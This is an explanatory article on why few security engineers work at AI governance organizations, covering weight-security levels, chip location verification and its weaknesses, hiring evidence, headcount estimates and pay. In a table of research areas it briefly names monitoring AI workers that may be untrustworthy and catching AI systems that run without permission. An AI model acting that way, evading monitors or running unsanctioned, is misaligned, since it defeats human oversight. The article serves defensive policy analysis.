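# Why security engineers rarely move into AI governance organizations

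## What would a security engineer do in an AI governance organization?

AI governance organizations are think tanks, nonprofits, university centers and government institutes that work on rules, standards or agreements for advanced artificial intelligence. Security engineers design, build, test or attack computer systems to make them withstand adversaries; the term also covers hardware security specialists, applied cryptographers and security researchers. Their work is relevant to AI governance because many proposed rules for AI depend on a technical safeguard. For example, a rule that a company must protect its best model from thieves, or that the buyer of a chip may not ship it on to another country, has little effect if an attacker can defeat the safeguard.

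Few experienced security engineers appear to work in AI governance organizations, though the number is uncertain. *AI security*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says that organizations trying to shape AI often lack sophisticated security knowledge. The guide is meant to persuade people to apply, and it gives no count to support this claim, which is an adviser's judgment.

### The organizations and what they produce

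The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that writes for officials. Its report *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check that buyers of AI chips obey American export controls. For most of them, it sets out the steps and who would carry out each one: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, the exporter, or an outside auditor.

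*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys technical methods that states could use to check one another's compliance with AI agreements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, describes a design for monitoring the network link between a whole AI data center and the outside world, instead of monitoring each chip inside. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.

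The labels overlap, since many think tanks, including RAND, a large American policy research institute, are legally nonprofits. Most of these organizations usually produce documents for others to use, such as frameworks, draft standards or memos to legislators' offices. Prototype code is less common.

### Kinds of security engineer

| Kind | Ordinary work | Use in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Secures networks, cloud accounts and data centers | Requirements for the places that store and run AI models |
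| Offensive | Attacks systems with the owner's permission (red-teaming) | Looks for ways to cheat a proposed check |
| Hardware | Protects chips and circuit boards against tampering | Designs or attacks functions on AI chips |
| Cryptography | Builds protocols that prove identity or keep data secret | Signed reports from chips, protection of the keys behind them |
| Compliance | Turns a standard into controls and evidence for auditors | Audit protocols, inspection procedures, license conditions |

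According to 80,000 Hours, demand is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Its list of useful skills also includes cryptography, red-teaming and threat modeling (working out who might attack a system and how). The list omits compliance, although governance proposals create much compliance work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts, ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among AI security needs. Compliance may be missing from the 80,000 Hours list because policy organizations already employ people who can write a procedure, but have fewer who can say how an adversary would get around it.

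### Setting security requirements for model weights

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model, so one task in governance is to say how well a company should guard them.

The usual reference is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, one of whom worked at the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. According to Irregular's summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, the team listed 38 distinct ways to steal weights, sorted attackers by capacity, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and estimated how feasible each attack would be for each class. It then defined five security levels, with preliminary benchmarks. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 concerns cybercrime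 syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a nation state has made its priority target.

With a scale like this, a rule can specify a level instead of listing products. The scale also shows why an engineer is needed. A policy analyst can compile known attacks from published cases, but judging whether a criminal gang could carry out a particular one probably takes someone who has done or stopped something similar.

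RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 method to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and five levels of its own. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a secret, so the engineer has to think about people and rooms as well as servers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) starts turning the top level of the 2024 scale into requirements for data centers.

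### Designing and attacking verification schemes

Verification means using technical checks to confirm that another party is following a rule about AI chips, training or use. Some proposals rely on a hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into or attached to an AI chip that reports or limits how or where someone uses it.

Much of the design work is deciding where to put the check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the check is built into the AI chip, tightening its security may mean delaying or replacing the whole chip, against the maker's commercial interest. The paper therefore looks at separate devices, and the Oxford design also puts the check on a separate device.

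The other half of the job is attack. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to identify a chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a secret key stored on it. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and their finishing order differs from chip to chip. Before sale, the verifier records each chip's results for many random inputs. After sale, a server sends the chip one of those inputs and checks both the answer and how long it took to arrive. On 24 rented Nvidia chips, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

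Tee and Happel then list ways to cheat, such as making the program run faster and using the time saved to hide a longer signal path. This would worry a security engineer because even a small speedup could hide a large move. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and a signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. An owner who cut the computation time by 0.1 percent would gain 2.9 milliseconds, enough to conceal a move of roughly 290 kilometers, since the signal has to travel there and back. Finding out whether anyone can do that takes repeated attempts to break the scheme, which Tee and Happel leave to future work.

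### Advising officials who draft rules

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have ended up in places such as China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

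The Chip Security Act leaves a lot to technical judgment. The version that a House committee passed in March calls for verification "to the maximum extent practicable, using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits and signals from the chip, and would need someone to tell it which techniques are feasible.

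The person who tells a legislator whether a technical requirement is feasible often works for the manufacturer. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes an interview with Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the chip-tracking bill, who said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do what the bill required. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The story relies on Foster's word, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, an engineer with no stake in the answer would be useful to a legislator in his position.

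Non-specialists can find some of the flaws in a draft. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, noticed that the bill describes audits as "periodic" and objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive. The problems in the next example are harder to see without a security background.

### An example: chips that report their location

If officials want exported AI chips to report where they are, GPS is a poor fit, partly because satellite signals often fail to get through data center walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. In the main alternative, a "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took.

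IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* calculates a chip's maximum distance from a landmark as *D* = 200 × *T* kilometers, where *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are about 300 kilometers apart, so a reply that reaches a Singapore landmark in under 1.5 milliseconds did not come over fiber from Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is much less conclusive, because the chip may have moved or the traffic may have taken a detour, as internet traffic often does.

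A security engineer who read this proposal would start with a few questions.

**Who holds the keys?** A valid signature shows that the reply came from something with the key, which need not be the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security issue, because another chip with a stolen key can pose as the original. Tee and Happel add that Nvidia's current protection is not meant to resist advanced attackers with physical access to the chip, who could use tools such as ion beams and laser microscopes. An engineer would also want to know who puts the keys on the chips and who keeps copies. If nobody asks, an owner might leave a decoy answering from the approved building and ship the real chip elsewhere. The government's register would still list the chip as present, so investigators who use it to decide where to search would search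 somewhere else.

**Who controls the machine?** The owner has the chip, the building and the cables. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Scott Best of the chip technology company Rambus explains that if a chip works out its position by timing replies from well-known servers, the operator of a private data center can set up fake servers a few milliseconds away. His remedy is to make the servers prove their identity too. The owner can also do nothing. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald outline, the exporter or end user starts the check when BIS asks for it, and a chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply at all. If the people writing a rule don't ask who controls the machine, they may leave the measurement to the party under suspicion and fail to specify what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

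A security engineer would estimate how much it costs to produce a false report. According to the 2024 IAPS paper, researchers built a working GPS-spoofing attack for about $200, far less than the price of an AI chip. Extracting a key from a chip, however, requires a laboratory. The paper sorts adversaries into three classes: those who spend little and fear discovery, those who spend more but still want to stay hidden, and those who spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A rule that ignores these differences may let a smuggling network comply with just a GPS receiver, or may make an ordinary cloud company pay for defenses against a foreign intelligence service.

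The question applies to physical inspection too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise testing whether the equipment runs as well as reading the labels.

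**What else could someone do with the function?** Reporting a chip's location is different from geofencing, which stops the chip from working outside an approved area. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that a remote shutdown function could create new vulnerabilities, because outsiders might gain access to it. If a drafter does not distinguish reporting from disabling, a reporting rule can become a requirement for a shutdown switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page advocating for the bill, quotes a clause that makes this distinction by stating that the law does not require a kill switch or geofencing.

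Whether such mechanisms can work well enough is a separate dispute among security experts.

### Company jobs and occasional advice

A security engineer can work on AI without joining a governance organization. Frontier AI companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train the most capable models, employ engineers to protect their model weights and data centers. These engineers can change the systems they worry about, whereas someone at a think tank writes requirements for other organizations' systems and may never see them from the inside. 80,000 Hours warns that colleagues at a think tank may have no security background, so a newcomer should expect little feedback.

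Security companies are harder to classify. Irregular sells red-teaming, model evaluations and audits to AI companies and governments, and 80,000 Hours lists both it and IAPS among places that work on verification. Three of its staff also co-wrote a policy research paper, *AI Security Priorities*. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. An engineer who joins Irregular may work on similar problems, but it is a business with customers, so joining it is not a move into a governance organization.

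Occasional advising is more common than its brief coverage in career guides suggests. The same paper drew on interviews and a workshop, and RAND's report on algorithmic insights used what RAND calls "expert engagements". A practitioner can contribute this way while keeping an ordinary job. But an adviser mostly answers questions someone else has framed, and is seldom there when the text is reworded.

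Some people change affiliation during a single project. Avellar did part of the work on chip exports during an IAPS fellowship and signed the paper as an independent researcher. Everett Smith did his work on *AI Security Priorities* while at RAND, and by publication he was chief operating officer of a startup that sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

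## How small is the number, and how well is it known?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the security engineers who work in AI governance organizations. The evidence that there are few of them is mostly one funder's failed attempt to hire a security expert, a rough estimate by an employee of the same funder, and the impressions of career advisers. Based on these sources, the number is probably in the dozens at most, but they are much weaker evidence about whether engineers turn such jobs down or whether the jobs exist at all.

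### The search that began in 2018

In February 2018 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, started looking for a full-time information security expert. About 16 months later it still hadn't found one, according to *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser, 2019), a post by two of its staff (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). The post appeared on the EA Forum, the main online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and argument. The forum's *Information security* page dates it to June 20, 2019.

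The expert would have judged which security measures were feasible and how well they would deter attackers, helped grantees put them in place, and built up the field of security experts who work on catastrophic risks. Some of those grantees studied biological threats and held findings that could help a weapons program. The job was mainly to protect organizations and did not include drafting rules for AI, so the search is indirect evidence about governance jobs. Still, a think tank looking for the same kind of person would probably have some of the same problems.

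Zabel and Muehlhauser gave seven reasons for the difficulty. Four of them are about what a good candidate could get elsewhere:

- Senior security professionals kept telling them that it was a "seller's market", where top people take a lot of money and time to attract.
- Talented experts had many other offers, often to manage large teams on big, interesting projects, with pay in the range of six to seven figures.
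- The work was unconventional and probably offered less prestige and less help with a later career than a job at a large technology company.
- The needs were varied and did not match a recognized job such as security analyst or chief information security officer, which could put off cautious candidates.

The remaining reasons are about the employer:

- Open Philanthropy knew little about the security field, so it found candidates hard to attract and hard to evaluate.
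- It was particularly careful about hiring someone who would see sensitive information and learn where systems were vulnerable.
- As a funder, it worried that grantees would feel pressure to work with its hire even if they had misgivings.

An employer with those last three worries could fail to fill a post even in a good market. Zabel and Muehlhauser don't report how many people applied, whether they made an offer, or whether anyone refused one. Their account is first-hand and unusually frank, but it covers one post at one organization, and they note that it is not Open Philanthropy's official view.

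In 2019 they also estimated that there was demand for roughly 3 to 15 people with serious security expertise to work on catastrophic risks, mostly in AI. They considered it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years. They thought it at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 in that time if advanced AI projects grew and cyberattacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

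These forecasts are of jobs, including those at AI companies, where security teams were tiny at the time and had a lot of room to grow. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. Hiring at a few companies could therefore have pushed demand past 75 without any new posts at think tanks.

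Since hiring established professionals had proved hard, Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested that people who already cared about catastrophic risks should consider training in security, for example on a top team at Google or in a government agency such as the NSA. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. People who took this route would appear in any count of security staff, but they would not be examples of security engineers moving into governance, because they cared about catastrophic risks before they trained in security.

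### An estimate of 120 people

The most detailed figure comes from *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving. She estimates that about 120 people have worked on significantly advancing a handful of neglected AI security problems with existential risk in mind, or "something like 40-60" full-time equivalents.

Chaver first identified the main areas where security work matters for advanced AI and compared how much attention each one gets. She then listed the organizations active in each area and estimated how many people at each were contributing to relevant projects. Six lines of her table correspond to the problems on her shortlist:

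| Work, with some of Chaver's examples | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Protecting model weights: putting the highest security level into practice, security rules for AI companies | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering: filtering training data, planning for sabotage | 30–50 |
| Controlling who can use a model: customer checks, licensing, functions on chips | 2–10 |
| Verification: checking what data centers train and run | 20–30 |
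| Using AI workers that may be untrustworthy: permissions, identity, monitoring | 5–15 |
| Catching AI systems that run without permission: network monitoring, response plans | 1–5 |

The lines add up to between 88 and 150, with a midpoint of 119, which is probably where "about 120" comes from. Chaver left out areas that she thought already had enough people and money. She estimates, for instance, that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure and 120 to 150 on securing code written by AI.

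She calls the investigation "relatively shallow", presents it as her own opinion rather than her employer's, and says she probably missed independent and non-public research, which would make the total too low. As a count of security engineers in governance organizations, however, the total is almost certainly too high.

One reason is that her figure includes company staff. In the process she describes, a policy research organization such as RAND defines a problem and proposes a strategy, a technical organization turns the proposal into something usable, and companies adopt it. Frontier AI companies and startups such as Irregular do much of the technical work, and she counts their staff as contributors. She gives no separate total for governance organizations.

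A contributor also does not have to be a security engineer. The number could include machine learning researchers who filter training data and policy analysts who write about security rules. Chaver refers to people who "have worked on" these problems, which may also include some who have since left.

If 120 people make up 40 to 60 full-time equivalents, each contributor would spend, on average, between a third and a half of a working week on these problems. Some may be occasional advisers who never changed jobs. The SL5 Task Force, which is developing a standard for the highest security level, brings together different stakeholders in a working group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

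If a third of the full-time equivalents were in governance organizations, that would be 13 to 20 worldwide. The one-third share is only an assumption, but even two-thirds would give no more than 40.

### Which skills are scarce

Chaver's list of scarce people is more specific than "security engineers". It begins with mid-career security engineers from frontier AI companies, national security, or hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run enormous cloud data centers). Next are people who have worked closely with machine learning systems, especially on infrastructure and hardware. She also wants people who can write standards and win over officials or companies, and leaders who can start new projects. She also values academic security researchers and experts in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified), but warns that academics can be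 hard to fit into projects meant for practical adoption.

A follow-up post, *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, lists the backgrounds needed for each problem. For verification, these are data center and hardware security, low-level experience with AI workloads, and intelligence work or defense against nation states. Protecting model weights calls for people who have written security standards, audited high-risk sites, or secured AI data centers. Very few people could have all the experience in either list, so an organization would probably need a small team, or would have to choose which experience to do without.

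80,000 Hours also reports a shortage and says the field has far more junior than senior people. This support is less independent than it seems. The guide lists Chaver in its acknowledgements, who works for the successor of the organization that ran the 2018 search, and Zabel and Muehlhauser discussed their reasoning with 80,000 Hours staff in 2019. All of them also want more people to apply. Their agreement should therefore count as roughly one informed opinion, though they may well be right, since funders and advisers see more of this job market than most people do.

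### Compared with the whole security profession

The obvious measure of how rare these people are is their share of the profession. The latest worldwide headcount seems to be in *Employers Must Act Cybersecurity Workforce Growth Stalls as Skills Gaps Widen* (2024) by ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals. It estimated the active workforce at 5.5 million.

120 ÷ 5,500,000 ≈ 1 in 46,000

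With 40 to 60 full-time equivalents instead, the ratio is between 1 in 92,000 and 1 in 138,000. These ratios are weak evidence about whether security engineers avoid governance work, because most of the 5.5 million could not do it.

ISC2 defines the profession broadly. For its 2021 study, it surveyed people who spent at least 25 percent of their time on security tasks, according to Security Magazine. That could include a skilled network administrator who handles security for a mid-sized firm but has never defended a system against a foreign intelligence service or examined a chip for signs of tampering.

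ISC2's *A Focus on Skills* (2025) explains that employers now consider missing skills more critical than missing staff. For the same reason, ISC2 left its usual estimate of the workforce gap out of *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people.

A better denominator would be the number of people with hyperscaler, national security or hardware security experience who are senior enough to work without much supervision. Nobody seems to have counted them, and part of the group works in secret. The choice of denominator changes the picture a great deal:

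| Assumed size of the qualified group | 120 contributors as a share |
|---|---|
| 5.5 million (everyone in ISC2's estimate) | 1 in 46,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 830 |
| 50,000 | 1 in 420 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 83 |

Only the first row uses a published workforce figure; the others are illustrations. If the qualified group were only 10,000, more than one percent of it would already be contributing to Chaver's shortlist, and it would be odd to call that neglect by the profession. But the numerator should also be narrowed, to people in governance organizations. With 15 such people and a qualified group of 50,000, the share falls to about 1 in 3,300.

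Even a well-measured share of security engineers moving into AI governance would need a comparison. Think tanks employ few people in every field, and most senior engineers never work for one. A low share would point to a problem specific to AI governance only if it were clearly lower than the share in a similar case, such as nuclear engineers who work on arms control.

### Perhaps there are few jobs to move into

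Moves into governance could be rare simply because there are few openings. If AI governance organizations worldwide advertised ten security posts a year, at most ten engineers a year could fill them, however many were interested.

Some evidence supports this explanation. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser saw demand for 3 to 15 people, including jobs at AI companies. 80,000 Hours describes many AI safety organizations as small, with few staff who have practical security experience, and says that government roles make up only a small fraction of the field. According to Chaver, policy researchers' proposals often have no technical organization outside the AI companies to work on them, which also means fewer jobs. In December 2025, Muehlhauser's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for a recruiter to headhunt such founders and offered $5,000 for a successful referral.

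However, the 2018 post was real and stayed empty. Chaver also writes that a number of policy research organizations, including RAND and IAPS, "can absorb more talent". But she is judging their capacity, not listing vacancies. A research director may want a security engineer and still have no budget for one.

A shortage of philanthropic money does not seem to be the limit. Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI work and expects philanthropic funding in its fields to grow (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*). But each grant needs someone who can assess it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to direct around $1 billion from its main funding partner to AI work that year. It also reported that most of the money available to the field was waiting on a very small number of advisers, and that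 it routinely hired fewer people per round than planned.

In the comments, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff gave "infosec expert" as an example of a specialist role that more or less requires several years of experience. The shortage may make itself worse, because a funder with few people who can evaluate security projects may fund fewer of those projects, which would leave fewer jobs for security engineers. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

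The same discussion shows why complaints from employers can't settle the matter. One commenter objected that organizations in this field plead for people and then turn away large numbers of capable applicants. Both can be true if the applicants are mostly junior and the vacancies senior, or if the screening is poor. The wider security industry is similarly unclear about what counts as a shortage. Ross (2025), in *Information Security Matters*, collected published figures for unfilled security jobs that ranged from 2.8 million to 4.8 million. The highest matches ISC2's workforce gap, which measures how many more people the profession is thought to need, whether or not employers have budgeted for them.

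The total is probably so small in good part because there are few posts, but that cannot explain why a funded post stayed open for 16 months. The two explanations, few posts and difficulty filling them, also overlap, because an employer who doesn't expect to fill a post may never advertise it, leaving no record of the vacancy.

### How someone could count

No one seems to have published data on how many security posts AI governance organizations advertise, how long they take to fill them, or what professional backgrounds their staff have. Collecting this data would be tedious but not especially difficult, because there are probably few enough organizations for one or two people to go through them all in a few months.

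A count would start with a public list of organizations and a rule for inclusion, so that others could dispute both. Researchers would then check each organization's staff page and record who had, say, five years of paid security work before joining. They would count fellows, part-time advisers and permanent staff separately. Yearly archived copies of the pages since 2019 would show who arrived, who left and where they went. Two people would classify the biographies independently, since "worked on cybersecurity" can describe a penetration tester or someone who wrote a policy memo.

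Job advertisements are harder to count. Job boards record details such as the employer, the age of the posting and the category, but the categories can mislead. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a security job at OpenAI under "AI safety & policy", so counting by category would mix company jobs with governance jobs. A researcher would have to read each advertisement to check that the employer is a governance organization and that the job requires security experience.

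A job advertisement may disappear because the employer hired someone, gave up or ran out of money, so anyone doing the count would have to ask the organizations how many qualified people applied, how many offers they made, and how many candidates turned them down and why. If a post drew no qualified applicants, engineers probably hadn't heard of it or weren't interested. Refused offers would suggest problems with pay, location or career prospects, while many rejected applicants with experience would suggest that the obstacle was the employer. If the few posts that existed filled quickly, the shortage would mostly be of jobs.

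The count would still miss posts that organizations fill through personal contacts or create for a particular person. Those could be a large share of the posts in a field this small, so whoever does the count should also ask recent hires how they got their jobs.

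## How much pay would a security engineer give up, and to whom?

How much pay a security engineer would give up to join an AI governance organization depends on what other job they would have. A mid-career engineer who left a frontier AI company for the US government's AI testing center could give up about $660,000 in salary over four years, and perhaps more than twice that with bonus and shares included. An engineer in an ordinary security job might lose very little, or even earn more.

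### What employers advertise

Several US states require employers to put a salary range in job advertisements. These ranges seldom include the value of company shares, which can be a large part of total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares).

Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer*, a job advertisement for people with 5 to 15 or more years of experience, lists a base salary of $320,000 to $405,000, plus shares and possibly a bonus. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026), one level up, lists $405,000 to $485,000 for people with at least eight years of experience. OpenAI's ranges overlap with these. Its *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists $266,000 to $445,000, its *Security Researcher, Agentic AI Threats* (2026) lists $293,000 to $405,000, and its advertisement for an offensive security engineer lists $347,000 to $490,000. All three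 OpenAI jobs also include shares.

Most security jobs pay much less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, the US median was $129,180 in May 2025, and the best-paid tenth earned more than $199,850. Pay varied little by industry, with a median of $138,650 in the information industry and $125,420 in consulting. The category is broad and includes people who install firewalls and monitor networks for ordinary firms. The job aggregator Fast AI Jobs gives a rough middle figure, a median of $210,000, beside its copy of Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* (2026), but that median covers only the 112 security engineer salaries on its own board.

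The main US government employer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026 CAISI advertised for people to test the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. The post is under a special pay-for-performance system, which NIST says helps it recruit "top talent".

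NIST's special pay scale still stops at $197,200, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026) shows is a legal limit on ordinary federal salaries. CAISI also has an office in San Francisco, where rival employers pay the most. NIST's San Francisco pay chart (2026) raises the bottom of the range to $133,060 to reflect local wages, but the top stays at $197,200.

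The UK's AI Security Institute can pay more. *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, its job advertisement from July 2026, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000, outside the pay framework for the British government's other digital staff. The institute adds a "technical allowance" to a civil service salary. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the base salary of £74,605. *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, also from the institute, explains that the allowance is an ordinary part of the paycheck. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary alone, or about £21,600 a year at the top level.

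The allowance appears to matter a lot. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year security engineering post in June 2026 at £45,505 to £51,465. Pay at the AI Security Institute's lowest level starts about a quarter above the top of that range, although the Turing post may be more junior.

| Employer and post | Yearly salary | On top of salary |
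|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, offensive security | $347,000–$490,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, staff level | $405,000–$485,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security | $266,000–$445,000 | Shares |
| Anthropic, senior level | $320,000–$405,000 | Shares, possibly a bonus |
| OpenAI, security research | $293,000–$405,000 | Shares, bonus for some staff |
| All US information security analysts (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Median $129,180; top tenth above $199,850 | Varies |
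| CAISI, agent security (NIST) | $121,785–$197,200 | Federal benefits |
| AI Security Institute, security engineering | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension worth 28.97% of base |
| The Alan Turing Institute, offensive security | £45,505–£51,465 | Staff benefits |

At an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound, £145,000 is about $196,000, so the British and American government posts have almost the same maximum salary.

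The table has no salary figure for a security engineer at RAND, IAPS, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Britain. It also has none for large technology firms such as Google. The missing think tank salaries matter more, because the shortage is largely at those organizations and any estimate of their pay has to rely on other employers' figures.

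### Four years for one engineer

Suppose an engineer with ten years of experience earns a salary of $362,500 at a frontier AI company, the middle of Anthropic's senior range, plus a 10 percent bonus. The engineer has also just received shares worth $800,000. The shares vest over four years, so the engineer comes to own a quarter of them each year and loses the rest by leaving early. The bonus and share grant are invented because the companies' job advertisements don't give a value for either.

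The engineer is considering two other jobs. One, at CAISI, pays the legal limit of $197,200. The other, at a nonprofit, pays the US median for information security analysts, $129,180. Salaries stay flat for four years, and all figures are before tax.

| Over four years | Frontier AI company | CAISI | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1,450,000 | $788,800 | $516,720 |
| Bonus | $145,000 | $0 | $0 |
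| Unvested shares | $800,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $2,395,000 | $788,800 | $516,720 |
| Loss from moving | | $1,606,200 | $1,878,280 |

Half of the loss from moving to CAISI comes from the shares, which makes it very sensitive to their price:

loss = $806,200 + value of the unvested shares

If the shares become worthless, the engineer gives up $806,200. If they double in value, the loss is about $2.4 million, and if they rise fivefold, it is $4.8 million. An engineer who expects the company to grow quickly will therefore expect to give up much more than a comparison of salary ranges would show. But holders of private company shares can usually sell them only when the company allows it, so they may have to wait to turn a high valuation into cash.

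An engineer who moves later gives up less of the original grant. Halfway through the four years, only $400,000 of it would be left to vest, though any new shares the company had added could increase the loss. An engineer whose shares have all vested has less to lose and probably has substantial savings, so governance organizations might do best to approach people at that point.

Vested shares can cause a different problem in government. CAISI staff must file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after. US conflict-of-interest law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect companies they own shares in. CAISI tests the models of frontier AI companies, so a former employee of one might have to sell shares that are hard to sell, or stay away from the work they know best.

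The gap widens with seniority because company salaries keep rising after federal salaries stop. An engineer in the middle of Anthropic's staff range, at $445,000, would earn $1,780,000 in salary over four years. Moving to CAISI would mean giving up $991,200 of that, compared with $661,200 for the senior engineer in the example. An engineer who moved from the bottom of OpenAI's infrastructure range to the bottom of CAISI's range would give up $576,860 over four years.

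Someone who has never worked at a frontier AI company faces a very different choice. A US security analyst on the median wage would lose about $7,400 a year at the bottom of CAISI's salary range and gain $68,000 at the top. Even an analyst earning $199,850, the threshold for the best-paid tenth, would lose only $2,650 a year by moving to the top of CAISI's range.

### How far pay explains the shortage

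80,000 Hours reports that, to its surprise, nonprofits and small companies can pay "on par" with other security roles. It says that government pays less and that frontier companies "pay a lot". This seems to count against low pay as the reason few security engineers move into AI governance, since a nonprofit that matches market pay should be able to hire them.

The guide gives no figures, and "other security roles" could refer to jobs paying almost anything between the median of $129,180 and the salaries at Anthropic. A nonprofit salary of $150,000 would be higher than typical security pay but less than half the salary of the engineer in the example. The claim can therefore be true while pay remains a serious obstacle for some of the people governance organizations most want, such as the engineers from frontier AI companies on Chaver's list.

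Pay is a weaker explanation for the engineers from national security on the same list. Many of them are federal employees, whose salaries mostly stop at or near the same limit as CAISI's. If they move to CAISI they may lose nothing, and a nonprofit that pays as well as 80,000 Hours describes might even give them a raise. If few of them make the move, something other than salary is probably holding them back. (Contractors, who often earn more than civil servants, are a different matter.)

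Machine-learning researchers could also earn very high pay at frontier AI companies, yet AI safety nonprofits such as Redwood Research employ some of them. If a large pay gap were enough to keep people away, these nonprofits would struggle to exist. The likely difference is that many of these researchers already cared about AI risk when they chose their field, whereas a typical security engineer did not.

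The existence of safety nonprofits shows that some people accept a pay cut to work at one, but not that security engineers are less willing to do so than machine-learning researchers. There is no good data on how many researchers take a pay cut, how large it is, or how many refuse one. A few hundred willing researchers could staff every safety nonprofit and still be a tiny fraction of their profession. The same might be true of security engineers, a smaller share of whom have heard of these jobs.

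Open Philanthropy's failed search doesn't settle the question either, because Zabel and Muehlhauser did not report what salary they had in mind. Low pay would be a much more plausible explanation for a post that stayed empty at $150,000 than for one that stayed empty at $400,000.

Funders could test whether pay is the main obstacle by funding a handful of posts at $362,500 each. Ten would cost $3.6 million a year in salary, less than 0.4 percent of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to direct to AI work in 2026. This would match the salary but not the shares, and a small think tank might hesitate to pay one engineer far more than its director. If qualified engineers still refused, the cause would have to be something else, such as the move's effect on their prestige and later job prospects.

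### Purpose, access and pay in the same job

For an engineer already worried about AI, a think tank's most serious competitor is probably a frontier AI company's own security team. Anthropic and OpenAI can offer both more money than a nonprofit and work on the problem that worries the engineer, while a bank or an online retailer can offer only the money.

AI companies aim their job advertisements partly at people who care about AI safety. Anthropic's advertisement for a staff-level engineer lists "passion for AI safety" among the qualities of a good candidate. The engineer would design systems that protect model weights and build the credentials that machines in a training cluster use to prove their identity. Anthropic describes the work as largely "greenfield", so a new engineer would help choose the design instead of patching an old one.

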